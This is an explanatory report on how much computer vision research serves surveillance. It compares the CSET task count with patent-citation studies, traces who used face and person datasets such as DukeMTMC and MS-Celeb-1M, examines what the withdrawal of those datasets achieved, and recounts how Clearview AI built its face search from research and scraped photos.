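The count began with CSET's collection of more than 100 million publications, merged from six databases. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, picked out the computer vision papers. A second program, SciREX, then searched their titles and abstracts for research tasks, meaning the particular problems that papers address, such as detecting objects or reading handwritten digits. Jain, van Zuylen and colleagues (2020) had built SciREX to extract tasks, methods, datasets and metrics from whole papers, and Acharya and colleagues retrained it on data from Papers With Code.

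The program found over a million task terms in the papers from 2019. Most appeared in fewer than ten papers, and only about a hundred appeared in 200 or more. Acharya and colleagues sorted those hundred by hand. Many were general-purpose tasks, such as object detection, and these together appeared in roughly half of the year's 68,400 papers. Among the terms tied to one application, surveillance of people was the largest group and supplied four tasks. Two more, crowd counting and face spoofing detection, came from a search for the fastest-growing tasks.

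| Task | What the program does | Possible surveillance use |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | matches a face to a database of faces | identifying people in public places |
| Person re-identification | finds the same person again at another time or place | following someone from camera to camera |
| Action recognition | labels what a person is doing, such as running | picking out abnormal behaviour in a crowd |
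| Emotion recognition | labels a person's emotion from a photo or video | looking for security threats in stations |
| Crowd counting | counts the people in an image | monitoring protests |
| Face spoofing detection | notices attempts to fool a face recognition system | stopping activists from hiding their identity |

All six tasks also have harmless uses. Face spoofing detection, for example, protects face logins against fraud, and Acharya and colleagues concede that it may have only a limited link to surveillance.

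Researchers often have several names for one task, so Acharya and colleagues looked for terms that SciREX tended to treat as synonyms, checked what they meant, and repeated the search until it turned up nothing new. The published list has 40 terms, although Acharya and colleagues give the total as 39. A paper counts if the program extracts any of them.

Some of the groupings are loose. "Face detection" counts as face recognition, although detecting a face does not identify the person, and "person detection" counts as re-identification. "Pedestrian detection" is not on the list. The invented pedestrian detector that ended up in a car park would count if its abstract used the term "person detection", but might not if it used "pedestrian detection" instead.

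### Tasks outside the count

Acharya and colleagues wanted to count only the surveillance of people, so they left out tasks such as vehicle re-identification, which means recognising the same car in several images. They also left out tasks with many applications. Image denoising, for example, cleans up wedding photos as well as security footage, and face alignment prepares a picture for face recognition or a photo filter. A paper on either task still counts if the program finds one of the 40 terms.

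More surprisingly, the list omits "video surveillance" and "public safety". Acharya and colleagues reasoned that neither term refers to a specific research problem, and that both can cover the monitoring of vehicles. The six tasks catch only 26% of the vision papers that contain these terms. The missing papers are few, however, and the total would have stayed below 7% even if they had been included.

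The low figure therefore depends much more on excluding general-purpose tasks. If every paper with a common general-purpose task also counted, on the grounds that better object detection improves surveillance too, the share for 2019 would be at least about half.

### Errors in the extracted tasks

Jain and colleagues tested the original SciREX on a set of scientific abstracts, where its precision and recall were both about 64%. (On full papers both were slightly above 70%.) With equal precision and recall, a total can be right even when many of the individual labels are wrong:

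- Items flagged ÷ true items = recall ÷ precision

If 1,000 papers addressed a task, a program with these scores would find 640 of them and wrongly include 360 others, for a total of 1,000.

An outside test suggests that the errors may not cancel. *Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction* (2022) reports that SciREX usually extracts too many items when identifying those central to a paper. For dataset names, precision was 39% and recall 88%, which would make a count more than twice too high (0.88 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 2.3).

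The CSET version also seems to extract too many terms. It found a million in 68,400 papers, or about 15 per paper, and few papers address 15 tasks. A paper on image compression might therefore count as surveillance research because its abstract mentions face recognition as a possible use. The 40 terms are common, distinctive phrases, which SciREX probably handles better than most, but Acharya and colleagues give no precision or recall for their version. They call their analysis "conservative", which fairly describes their choice of tasks, but the program could still have flagged too many papers for those tasks.

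### China's share, and everyone else's

The surveillance share of computer vision research stayed fairly stable from 2015 to 2019 and varied little between regions. In 2019 it was 4% in the United States and the European Union, 6% in China, and between 7% and 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

Countries differed far more in how many papers they published. China's share of the world's surveillance papers rose from 36% in 2015 to 42% in 2019. Acharya and colleagues divided each international paper equally among the countries involved, which lowers the totals of countries whose researchers often work with foreign colleagues. The five largest producers over the whole period were:

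| Country | Papers with at least one author there | Total after dividing shared papers | Share written with foreign co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6,293 | 5,600 | 21% |
| United States | 1,894 | 1,326 | 56% |
| India | 1,681 | 1,596 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 751 | 483 | 64% |
| Australia | 496 | 319 | 65% |

India moves ahead of the United States when credit for internationally co-written papers is split between the countries involved. More than a quarter of the American papers (525 of 1,894) also had an author in China, so ranking countries gives a rather artificial picture of who did the work.

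China's lead came mostly from the size of its research effort. Chinese researchers published a great deal of AI research, and 39% of it was in computer vision in 2019, compared with 30% worldwide. If they had devoted only 4% of their vision papers to surveillance, as Americans did, they would still have published about 3,700 such papers, nearly three times the American total. At one point Acharya and colleagues instead attribute China's output to an unusually strong focus on surveillance within computer vision, which their own percentages don't support.

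These figures cover only papers in English, because both programs were trained on English text, so the true Chinese share is probably higher. Acharya and colleagues mention an earlier CSET analysis of publications by China's security forces, most of them in Chinese. For 2010 to 2019, it found 470 computer vision publications by the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police. The figures for every country also leave out classified research and unpublished company work.

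### The growth of person re-identification

Chinese researchers did specialise in some tasks. Re-identification grew from 150 papers in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019. China produced 56% of the papers over the period and nearly two-thirds in the final year. Crowd counting and face spoofing detection also grew by more than 30% a year but remained small, at 189 and 83 papers. China produced nearly half of the 2019 papers on these two tasks. Face recognition, with over a thousand papers in 2019, grew much more slowly.

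Another CSET team counted re-identification papers in a different way and got similar results. *Measuring AI Development* (Clark, Miller and Gelles, 2021) used a map that groups publications by their citations to one another, instead of a list of task terms. The team chose 14 central papers on re-identification and found 12 of them in the same group, which contained 3,282 papers from 2010 to 2020 and grew by an average of 40% a year. China accounted for 58% of its authors' country affiliations. This is only approximate confirmation of the 56%, because the group can include papers on tracking vehicles and both teams drew on the same collection of literature, but an error in SciREX could not have produced both results.

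Of the more than 600 organisations in the citation map, 76% were universities and only 6% were private companies. Papers with Chinese authors received 60% of the citations, about in proportion to their number. American papers received 24%, although the United States had only 13% of the affiliations.

These figures are dated, and the growth rates from 2015 to 2019 are a poor basis for projections. Clark and colleagues saw the number of re-identification papers level off in 2020. In September 2025, *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* reported that deep learning methods had almost saturated the benchmarks for the task, and that recent research had turned to training on unlabeled images.

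### Why one study finds 5% and the other 79% or 90%

The results of the CSET count and the patent study seem to contradict each other, but each percentage is a share of something different.

| Figure | Share of which papers | What makes a paper count |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | about 260,000 vision papers in English, 2015–2019 | one of 40 task terms in the title or abstract |
| 79% | 2,327 CVPR papers from 2010 to 2017 that patents cite | one of 57 words in at least one citing patent |
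| 90% | 100 CVPR papers from 2010 to 2020 that patents cite | data about people, their surroundings or their traces, found by reading the whole paper |

Much of the gap comes from the different denominators. The CSET count includes papers whether or not a patent cites them, so it is fairer to compare its 5.5% with the share of all CVPR papers that are cited by a surveillance patent, which is a little under a fifth.

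The choice of venue also matters, though its effect is harder to estimate. Kalluri and colleagues studied one leading conference, CVPR, while the CSET corpus includes journals and minor conferences from around the world. Patents probably cite a smaller share of the CSET papers. Nobody has published the share of CVPR papers that contain one of the 40 task terms, and it could be higher or lower than 5.5%.

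The 79% figure doesn't depend on a paper's subject, so a method for sharpening images counts if one patent for a security camera cites it. Acharya and colleagues give an example of why a paper's later use can matter more than its stated task. The most cited re-identification paper of 2019 described a system that tracked people across six cameras in a supermarket, and its authors attributed most of the recent progress to general techniques for training neural networks. CSET would not normally count the papers that introduced those techniques as surveillance research, although they did more for re-identification than many papers it does count.

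Later use can't explain the 90%, because the annotators classified the content of the papers. The main difference from the CSET count is the definition, which covers far more than CSET's six tasks. The annotators also read whole papers, while SciREX searched only titles and abstracts. Even the annotators' narrower category of bodies and body parts covered 71% of the papers, 13 times the CSET figure, though part of that difference may arise because patents tend to cite papers about people.

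Suppose a university group publishes a paper on a program that recognises faces in poor light. The paper counts in the CSET study if SciREX finds "face recognition" in the abstract. In the patent study, it counts only if a patent cites it. It would then almost certainly count, because a patent that builds on it will probably contain the word "face". If no patent cites it, the paper is left out of both the numerator and the denominator, even if a police force uses the code every day.

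A paper on a general object detector gets the opposite result. The paper tests the detector on pictures of 80 kinds of things, including dogs, bicycles and people, but discusses only "objects". CSET would leave it out as general-purpose research. An annotator who noticed the label "person" would probably class it under bodies. If five patents cited the paper, at least one would probably contain a listed word.

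The third paper describes a program that divides an image of a road into lanes, buildings, cars and pedestrians. CSET does not count it because its task is image segmentation. An annotator would place it at least under spaces that people use, or under bodies because the program marks pedestrians. A carmaker's patent that cites it will very likely contain "street" or "pedestrian", both on the list of 57 words. The patent study can therefore count all three papers, while CSET counts only the one on face recognition.

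The 5.5% is the best of the three figures for estimating how much computer vision research openly addresses identifying or monitoring people. The 90% measures how often patent-cited research from the leading conference deals with people and their surroundings. The 79% suggests that if a paper attracts patents, at least one of them will probably mention people, places or security. The 5.5% is of little use to someone deciding whether to work on general object detection, because it excludes that kind of work by design.

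The two studies also differ on whether surveillance research is growing as a share of the field. Acharya and colleagues found little change over five years, while Kalluri and colleagues found a rise from 50% to 79% between the 1990s and the 2010s. Both findings can be right. Typical words in the titles of CVPR papers changed from "shape" and "edge" to "action" and "person", and much of this shift towards people could have happened before 2015, when the CSET data begin.

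### Newer figures, for companies

Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, listed 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They searched the sponsors' websites, news reports and six databases for links to military or surveillance work, and found them for 44% of the sponsors. They found military links for 136 sponsors (29%) and only surveillance links for another 70 (15%).

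Their definition of surveillance is narrower in principle than the one in the patent study. It requires actual or potential harm, coercion or unequal power, so a robot vacuum cleaner would not normally qualify. But they label a whole company for any documented involvement. A large firm with one defence contract counts the same as a missile manufacturer, so the 44% does not measure how much vision research has a military or surveillance purpose.

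The breakdown by industry is more useful for comparison with the CSET count. Among sponsors in face recognition, 83% had military or surveillance links, which supports counting face recognition as a surveillance task. The figure was 79% for companies that collect and label data, mainly because of contracts with defence and law enforcement agencies, but data labelling is not one of the six tasks. Some of these categories are small, with as few as three sponsors, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

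The national pattern among sponsors also differs from the pattern among papers. Half of the American sponsors had military or surveillance links, compared with 41% of the Chinese sponsors. Surveillance links were more common among Chinese sponsors (31%, compared with 13% of American sponsors), while military links were more common among American sponsors (38%, compared with 9% of Chinese sponsors). However, Garcia and Katirai recorded companies with both kinds of link only as military, which probably undercounts surveillance links more among American sponsors than among Chinese ones.

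## Face and person datasets, and what happened after they were withdrawn

Datasets are easier to trace than ideas because researchers who report a benchmark score have to name the benchmark. Adam Harvey, a researcher, and Jules LaPlace, a technologist, used papers reporting such scores to find out who was working with several public datasets of faces and pedestrians. After Harvey and LaPlace published their findings, some owners withdrew their datasets, and a team at Princeton University later measured how much the withdrawn datasets were still being used.

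### Eight cameras on a campus

In March 2014, computer scientists at Duke University in North Carolina set up eight cameras on their campus and recorded about 85 minutes of video from each, when students would be walking between classes. The recordings contain more than two million frames and show around 2,000 people. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the study, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces*.

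Duke's ethics board had approved a study in a defined indoor space, with data available to other researchers on request. The team instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. They did put up posters at the entrances to the area, with contact details for anyone who wanted their images erased, but nobody requested this.

The team published the dataset in September 2016 as DukeMTMC (multi-target, multi-camera). It was a benchmark for programs that follow several people at once through a network of cameras, and the accompanying paper listed security and surveillance among the possible applications.

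Most later users wanted the dataset for a simpler task, person re-identification, which needs only cropped pictures of people from different cameras rather than video. Other researchers could easily cut these pictures out of the frames. *DukeMTMC4ReID* (Gou, 2017) describes doing so with an off-the-shelf person detector. A rival version, DukeMTMC-reID, became far more popular. It has 16,522 training pictures of 702 people, 2,228 "query" pictures of 702 other people, and a gallery of 17,661 pictures to search. A program learns from the training pictures, then ranks the gallery by resemblance to each query. It scores well if other pictures of the same person come near the top. The whole set fits in a 162-megabyte file, according to the *Duke MTMC Dataset* listing on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data.

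### Tracing the users

Harvey and LaPlace called their project MegaPixels and later renamed it Exposing.ai. Harvey explains the method in the essay *Origins and Endpoints* (2021):

1. Collect the papers that cite the dataset's original paper.
2. Read each one to check whether its authors must have downloaded the images. Training or testing a program on them counts. A passing mention doesn't, and neither does using a model that somebody else had already trained on the images.
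3. Take the authors' institutions from the front page and place them on a map.

DukeMTMC had 143 verified citations from China, or 47.8% of the world total, and 57 from the United States. This implies a total of about 299 and an American share of about 19%.

*Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) lists the dataset users that caused the most alarm. Five are Chinese companies that work on surveillance: CloudWalk, Hikvision, Megvii, SenseNets and SenseTime. Two are military academies, the National University of Defense Technology and the Army Engineering University of the People's Liberation Army. A second list, for the United States and Europe, includes Microsoft, IBM and the Department of Homeland Security. Some papers appear on both lists, including one under CloudWalk and IBM and another under the National University of Defense Technology and University College London.

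The Chinese list has 13 entries. Nine are papers from the companies and academies, or about 6% of the 143 citations. The other four are two papers from a civilian university, a trade news article and a set of slides. Harvey may have listed only a selection, but the rest of the Chinese use presumably came mostly from universities, like re-identification research in general.

China's 47.8% share is somewhat below its 56% share of re-identification papers in the CSET count, so it is not surprisingly high. The military papers are a more specific finding, and the citation map adds little to it.

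Harvey and LaPlace counted uses of the data, then looked at who the users were. They did not judge each paper by a definition of surveillance, which is how Kalluri and colleagues judged patents. A paper from a military academy appears on the list because its authors work there, whatever the paper is about.

### Five datasets and the reasons their owners gave

The *Financial Times* published an investigation based partly on this tracing in April 2019. Duke's ethics board looked into the study and found what a university vice president called a "significant deviation" from the approved protocol. The university took the website down on 25 April.

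Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised that June in a letter in The Duke Chronicle, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). Tomasi took full responsibility for the breach but denied ever working on facial recognition. He wrote that the group studied the motion of objects, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other". That is a fair description of tracking research, and another example of the use of "object" that Kalluri and colleagues criticise. But regardless of Tomasi's own interests, other researchers later took low-resolution faces from the Duke footage for a face recognition dataset, QMUL-SurvFace, partly with money from a company that supplies police forces.

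Harvey and LaPlace traced other collections in the same way. The table includes the three that were withdrawn in 2019 partly because of their project, and two with a different history.

| Dataset | Contents | Source of the images | What the owners did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC | 2 million frames, about 2,000 people | campus cameras | withdrew it in April 2019 for breach of ethics approval |
| MS-Celeb-1M (Microsoft) | 10 million images, nearly 100,000 people | the web | withdrew it in spring 2019 "because the research challenge is over" |
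| Brainwash (Stanford) | 11,917 images | webcam in a San Francisco café | withdrew it by June 2019 "at the request of the depositor" |
| MegaFace (University of Washington) | 4.75 million faces | Flickr photo albums | stopped distributing it in June 2020, saying that the challenge was over |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (University of Massachusetts) | 13,233 images, 5,749 people | news photographs | kept it online and added a disclaimer |

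The "celebrities" in MS-Celeb-1M include journalists, academics and several well-known critics of face recognition. Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021) names 24 of them. Harvey's *Brainwash Dataset* (2021) reports that two projects at the National University of Defense Technology and a paper from Megvii used images of a café's customers. Stanford declined to tell The Stanford Daily whether the customers knew about the filming (*As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions*, 2020).

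Only Duke admitted a fault, and it did so in the student newspaper rather than on the page where researchers would look for the data. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) cites a case study of six prominent withdrawals, three of which, including those of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, came with no official reason. A researcher who found a dead link in 2019 could not tell whether the dataset had been withdrawn for ethical reasons or the server was broken.

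### Reading 946 papers

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied what happened next by following three datasets from a list of 54 face and person datasets. DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were the most cited of the withdrawn datasets. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), released in 2007, was old enough to show changes over more than a decade.

In December 2020 they collected the papers that cited each dataset or its better-known derivatives, which are new datasets made by relabelling, trimming or extending the original. They sampled 20% of these papers, up to a maximum of 400, spread over the years of publication. Peng then read the sampled papers and recorded which dataset or model, if any, each had used.

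| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or its derivatives | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers read | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Papers read that used the images or a model trained on them | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Derivative datasets found | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| Code repositories with pretrained models | 21 | 0 | 0 |

Citation is a poor measure of use, so Harvey and LaPlace were right to read papers before counting them. Only 41% of the sampled papers in the DukeMTMC group and 38% of those in the LFW group had used the data.

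In 42 of 446 cases, Peng could not tell exactly which data had been used, even after reading the paper. Seven papers, for example, mention a "cleaned" version of MS-Celeb-1M without specifying which of the several cleaned versions was used. One person did all the coding, so there is also no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed.

The derivatives often have a different purpose from the original. Peng and colleagues count 41 of them, made up of the 35 datasets in the table and six families of pretrained models. They judge that 21 enable a new application that raises ethical questions, such as recognising people who wear masks. Seven add labels, in some cases for race or gender.

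Use continued after the withdrawals. In papers published in 2020, the sample contains 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives. Since the samples cover about a fifth of each group, the full totals would be roughly 365 and 270. CSET counted almost 600 re-identification papers in 2019, so the Duke images may have appeared in around half of the field's work the year after Duke took them down. (This is a loose comparison, because the two teams searched different collections of papers.)

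Some of those papers probably began before April 2019. Peng and colleagues point out that a paper from 2020 might already have been under review when the data was withdrawn, or its authors might never have heard about the withdrawal. We therefore can't tell from the 2020 figures how many researchers knowingly ignored a withdrawal, only that conferences and reviewers were still accepting papers that used the data.

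### What the licences allowed

Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited users from sharing the images or anything derived from them. DukeMTMC had a Creative Commons licence that allowed anyone to copy and adapt the dataset for non-commercial purposes, as long as derivatives kept the same terms. LFW had no licence.

A "non-commercial" restriction does not necessarily exclude police forces or armies, because they are not businesses. A military academy that published research on the Duke images was therefore probably within the terms. It was also unclear whether the restriction covered a model trained on the images.

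Peng and colleagues checked whether the people who made derivatives had kept the non-commercial restriction. All four DukeMTMC derivatives that they could check had a non-commercial clause, as did four of the seven datasets derived from MS-Celeb-1M. Only three of the 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M had such a clause. The paper's own breakdown shows that nine of the other 18 had licences that permit commercial use and nine had no licence, which normally means that nobody has permission to reuse the material. Its description of all 18 as released under commercial licences is therefore not quite right.

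To find out whether companies use such models, Peng and colleagues read 14 online discussions about whether doing so was legal. One participant explained that almost everyone assumes data licences don't apply to trained models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". PyTorch and Keras, two widely used programming tools, come with models trained on ImageNet, another non-commercial dataset. Their representatives suggested that commercial use was generally fine but would not give an official answer.

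The study calls this evidence tentative and anecdotal. Arvind Narayanan later made the point more strongly in a Princeton CITP blog post, *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, writing that "many companies" get around licences by downloading pretrained models. That is quite likely true, but forum posts and repositories show only that doing so would be easy.

### What a withdrawal can stop

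Duke's withdrawal of the dataset ended access to the original video. Peng and colleagues searched for copies of the full dataset and found none, so new researchers could no longer train a multi-camera tracker on it or make new derivative datasets from its frames.

Hardly anyone needed the original video by 2020, because the cropped pictures in DukeMTMC-reID were enough for re-identification. Of the 73 uses that year, 72 were of derivative datasets, and 63 of those were of DukeMTMC-reID. This small file remained available from other people's pages after Duke closed its own website.

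Microsoft's withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M achieved even less. By 10 June 2019 somebody had posted the whole dataset on Academic Torrents, where users in at least nine countries had downloaded it 44 times. That October, Imperial College London and a Chinese group, InsightFace, ran a face recognition contest that gave entrants cropped faces from the dataset, with prizes from Huawei and another company. In November a Microsoft researcher co-wrote a paper that used the dataset to train a program for analysing facial movements. The project also released a smaller version of the data.

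Pretrained models are even harder to withdraw than datasets. A face recognition network learns to turn photographs into lists of numbers that are more similar for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Deleting the photographs in MS-Celeb-1M doesn't change the weights of a network trained on them, so someone who downloads those weights can still compare faces, including faces that were never in the dataset, without having a copy of it.

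Of the 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020, 26 were through pretrained models, 17 through derivative datasets, and 11 through the original. Harvey and LaPlace leave the pretrained-model papers out of their maps because using such a model doesn't prove that anyone acquired the images. Their rule is sensible for tracing copies of people's photographs, but it misses much of the dataset's influence.

A dataset's creators can also use its withdrawal to warn researchers against using it. In 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found offensive labels in Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, its creators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took it down. They asked researchers to stop using it and to delete their copies. Papers With Code wrote on its page for the dataset that nobody should use it.

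Some researchers appear to have taken notice. *NEVIS'22* (2022), a benchmark built from 30 years of vision datasets, excludes every dataset its creators knew had been withdrawn. The paper also discusses how to make a system that keeps learning forget a dataset withdrawn after the system has learned from it, but offers no solution. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a thesis that includes the Tiny Images audit, credits the audit with inspiring ImageNet's makers to blur the faces in their pictures and others to build PASS, a vision dataset with no people in it. This account of the audit's influence comes from its own author, so it isn't neutral, but both changes did happen.

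MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC lacked the warning, which predictably led to confusion. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts asking where the two datasets were still available. Two of the posts mentioned the privacy investigations.

Withdrawals can also destroy evidence. When Microsoft and Duke closed their websites, the official copies of the licences disappeared, just when the makers of derivatives needed to know the terms. After Stanford removed Brainwash, the links between its paper and the two Chinese military papers disappeared from Semantic Scholar, the index that Harvey and LaPlace had relied on. Harvey regards this as censorship. Whatever the reason, anyone who repeated the search later would have missed the finding that led to the withdrawal.

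Peng and colleagues recommend that creators who withdraw a dataset state plainly that nobody should use it, including any remaining copies and derivatives, and that conferences require authors to check whether their datasets have been withdrawn. Narayanan adds that a shared repository could let creators contact everyone who has downloaded a dataset. The dataset owners in 2019 had no such way to ask their users to delete the files.

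### Would use have fallen anyway?

The withdrawals may have had an effect despite the 2020 counts. Research on re-identification had been growing by about 40% a year, so the number of papers using the Duke images could have risen even if many researchers gave them up.

A later fall would be just as ambiguous, because researchers also abandon benchmarks for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as near-perfect scores or the release of a larger dataset.

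Comparing DukeMTMC-reID with a similar benchmark that nobody withdrew would help separate the effect of withdrawal from that of ageing, which should affect both datasets. Market-1501 is an obvious candidate because it also contains pictures of pedestrians on a campus, dates from 2015, and often appears in the same papers as DukeMTMC-reID.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of re-identification papers using Market-1501 fell from 80% before the Duke images were withdrawn to 60% three years later, while the share using the Duke images fell from 60% to 15%. Market-1501 would have lost a quarter of its share without being withdrawn. At the same rate of decline, the Duke images would have fallen from 60% to 45%. The remaining drop, from 45% to 15%, would be a reasonable estimate of the withdrawal's effect.

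The estimate would be wrong if researchers also gave up Market-1501 because of the publicity about Duke, or if one benchmark had become easier than the other. It would still be far better than comparing use of the Duke images only with their earlier use. Peng and colleagues did not compare the two benchmarks, and with data only up to December 2020 they could not have learned much from doing so.

### A company's paper is not its product

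A sceptic could accept every count so far and still doubt that any of it matters for surveillance. Hikvision engineers who publish a re-identification method's score on DukeMTMC are showing other researchers that the method works, but the cameras Hikvision sells might use a different method, trained on the company's own footage. The firms with the most customers may need public datasets least, because large companies have plenty of their own data. Harvey's essay mentions a reported internal collection at Google of over 200 million face images, 20 times the size of MS-Celeb-1M.

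Harvey argues that a benchmark influences a system even when engineers use it only for testing, because they keep the versions that score well. A company that chose a method because it scored well on the Duke images has benefited from them, even if it later trained its product on other images.

Kashmir Hill, a reporter at the *New York Times*, used a public records request to obtain the list of people who had asked to download MegaFace. Harvey's *MegaFace Dataset* (2021) reports requests from the Danish and Turkish police, Europol, Hikvision, a Russian security contractor, and the head of Clearview AI, which sells face search to police forces. Police forces rarely publish computer vision papers, so counting citations would have missed most of these requesters. Harvey also found a 2018 Chinese patent whose inventors tested their face recognition method on MegaFace and included some of its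 pictures in their figures.

Companies use benchmark scores in advertising too. Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems promoted with their results on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). One, for face recognition at entrances, is advertised as 99.88% accurate. LFW's creators had accepted results from commercial systems on their results page for years, but in 2019 they added a disclaimer to the dataset. It says that they published LFW to help research, not to vet commercial algorithms before deployment, and that it contains very few children or people over 80 and relatively few women.

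The advertised score has another weakness. In the standard LFW test, the software must judge whether the two photographs in each of 6,000 pairs show the same person. An accuracy of 99.88% means about seven mistakes, and the test's creators know of at least six mislabelled pairs.

None of this shows that a deployed surveillance system used the footage of Duke students. Peng and colleagues found no clear evidence of commercial use of DukeMTMC, but they say that most of their analysis does not cover use outside published research. In 2021 Huawei released code that loads DukeMTMC-reID and three other benchmarks, under a licence that permits commercial use of the code. The release shows that a large company still supported the dataset two years after its withdrawal, but not that Huawei sold anything built with it. Duke said it had "no way of knowing" what people had done with the data.

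The objection therefore shows that these citations do not prove the images are in products. It is weaker for pretrained models, because a company can use the same file in both a paper and a product without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

### Where the datasets are in 2026

Most of the images are still accessible. Academic Torrents listed DukeMTMC-reID in May 2026, and its entry for *MS-Celeb-1M* was online in June. A listed dataset may not download, because the site depends on users to keep their copies online. LFW is easier to get, since Voxel51's *Labeled Faces in the Wild* page offers it through a standard software tool with a few lines of code.

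It is harder to establish whether researchers still use the withdrawn datasets than whether the datasets are still available. The Princeton count ends in 2020, and the best later evidence concerns re-identification benchmarks in general. The 2025 review found those benchmarks nearly saturated, which suggests that researchers have a growing technical reason to stop using the Duke images. A decline in their use would therefore not be enough to show that the withdrawal worked.

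The replacements serve only some of the purposes of the old datasets. In 2022 Microsoft researchers released DigiFace-1M, which contains over a million computer-rendered images of faces for training. Researchers who train on synthetic faces still generally test on real ones, often on LFW, because the aim is to recognise real people. Sony's FHIBE, from 2025, consists of about 10,000 photographs of people who consented and were paid. It is mainly meant for testing systems for bias, and it has about a thousandth as many images as MS-Celeb-1M. PASS avoids the question of consent by leaving people out, so it can't be used to train a program to tell faces apart.

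A new training set also doesn't change models that already exist. A developer who wants face recognition in 2026 can use free pretrained weights instead of choosing between scraped and synthetic images to train on. Those weights rarely come with a full account of what they were trained on.

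## From papers and patents to products in use

Clearview AI, a New York company whose software identifies strangers from a photograph, is an unusually well-documented case of published research ending up in a surveillance product. Kashmir Hill, the reporter who obtained the list of MegaFace requests, traced the company's history from the papers its founder read to the police officers who became its customers. She revealed the company in the *New York Times* in January 2020 and published a book about it in 2023.

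An officer uploads a picture of someone's face, and Clearview shows other pictures of that face from the public web, each with a link to its source. The links can lead to a name, a workplace and social media accounts.

### What Clearview took from research

Hoan Ton-That, who built the technology, was not a computer vision researcher. He dropped out of college in Australia at 19, moved to San Francisco, and made Facebook quizzes and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people's photographs. He moved to New York in 2016, looked for a new idea, and started reading academic papers on artificial intelligence, according to Hill's first article, quoted in *Why don't we get the news we need?* (Boykis, 2020).

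In a talk at the University of Virginia's law school, Hill said that Ton-That's progress from joke apps to Clearview "speaks to the power of open-source technology". Ton-That told Hill that he "was standing on the shoulders of giants" and credited earlier researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Hill describes the borrowed tools only in general terms. The closest public link to a particular benchmark is the MegaFace request from the head of Clearview, but that request does not show that the company trained or tested anything on those pictures.

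The method is standard. According to *Steal Your Face*, a short account of the software, it turns each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists, as the networks trained on MS-Celeb-1M do.

But searching the web for a face is much harder than the usual benchmark test. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, a program judges whether each of 6,000 pairs of photographs shows the same person. Clearview compares each uploaded face with its whole collection, which held 3 billion faces in 2019. A program that wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a thousand would do well on the benchmark, but would produce about 3 million false matches for each uploaded face. Even one error per billion comparisons would produce three. Ranking the results by similarity helps, because the officer sees the closest faces first, but a test with 6,000 pairs cannot measure error rates as low as one in a billion. The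 benchmark scores that Ton-That could have read about were therefore poor evidence that his product would work.

### What Clearview added

A face search needs two sets of pictures. Developers use the first to train the network to compare faces, and it can show anybody. The program searches the second, which has to include the person in the officer's photo. Research datasets can supply the first set but not the second, because they include few of the people the police look for.

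Clearview built the second set by copying pictures from websites without asking the people in them. Hill told the digital rights group EFF that one of the first sources was Venmo, a payment app that made transactions public by default. Venmo's home page showed real payments as they happened, with the users' profile photos. Ton-That's program visited the page every few seconds, saved the photos and profile links, and collected millions of faces. Venmo, Facebook, LinkedIn and Google later sent letters demanding that Clearview stop, but as far as Hill knew, none of them sued and Clearview did not change its practices.

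The collection has since grown to 40 billion faces. Clearview says it adds about 75 million images a day, over seven times as many as MS-Celeb-1M contains.

Google and Facebook had built similar tools years earlier and decided not to release them. In 2011 Eric Schmidt of Google said this was the one technology the company had developed and then judged too dangerous to release. In *A secretive startup's quest to end privacy through facial recognition*, Hill therefore describes Clearview's achievement as "ethical arbitrage" rather than a technological breakthrough, because the company was willing to do what others were not.

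This convincingly explains why Clearview was first to sell such a tool, but research also mattered. Police officers told Hill that Clearview, unlike their older software, worked on people who wore hats or glasses or looked away from the camera. Much of that improvement came from neural network research published in the preceding decade. Without that research, a company with the same 3 billion pictures and the same lack of scruples would have had a much worse product.

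It is unclear from the officers' experience how much of their success came from better software and how much from the larger collection of photos. A detective in Gainesville, Florida, had a stack of unsolved fraud cases in which the state's face recognition system had found no matches. He ran the photos through Clearview and got "hit after hit". The older police systems searched mugshots and sometimes driver's licence photos, so the suspects may not have been in them. Running both programs on the same pictures would show how much the software contributed, and this is possible in principle because Clearview also has a version that customers can use on their own databases.

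### How Clearview reached the police

Clearview's founders had other uses in mind for their software before they decided to sell it to the police. Before the company had its current name, they used the software to screen ticket buyers for a party celebrating Donald Trump's inauguration, looking for left-wing infiltrators. Hill learned about this from a presentation the founders had prepared for the Hungarian government, which they hoped would buy the software for border control.

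They also approached hotels, property companies and billionaires. In the interview *Your Face Belongs to Us* (Hendrix, 2023), Hill said they settled on the police largely by coincidence, after a security executive who was vetting the app for a New York property company introduced them to former colleagues in the city's police department.

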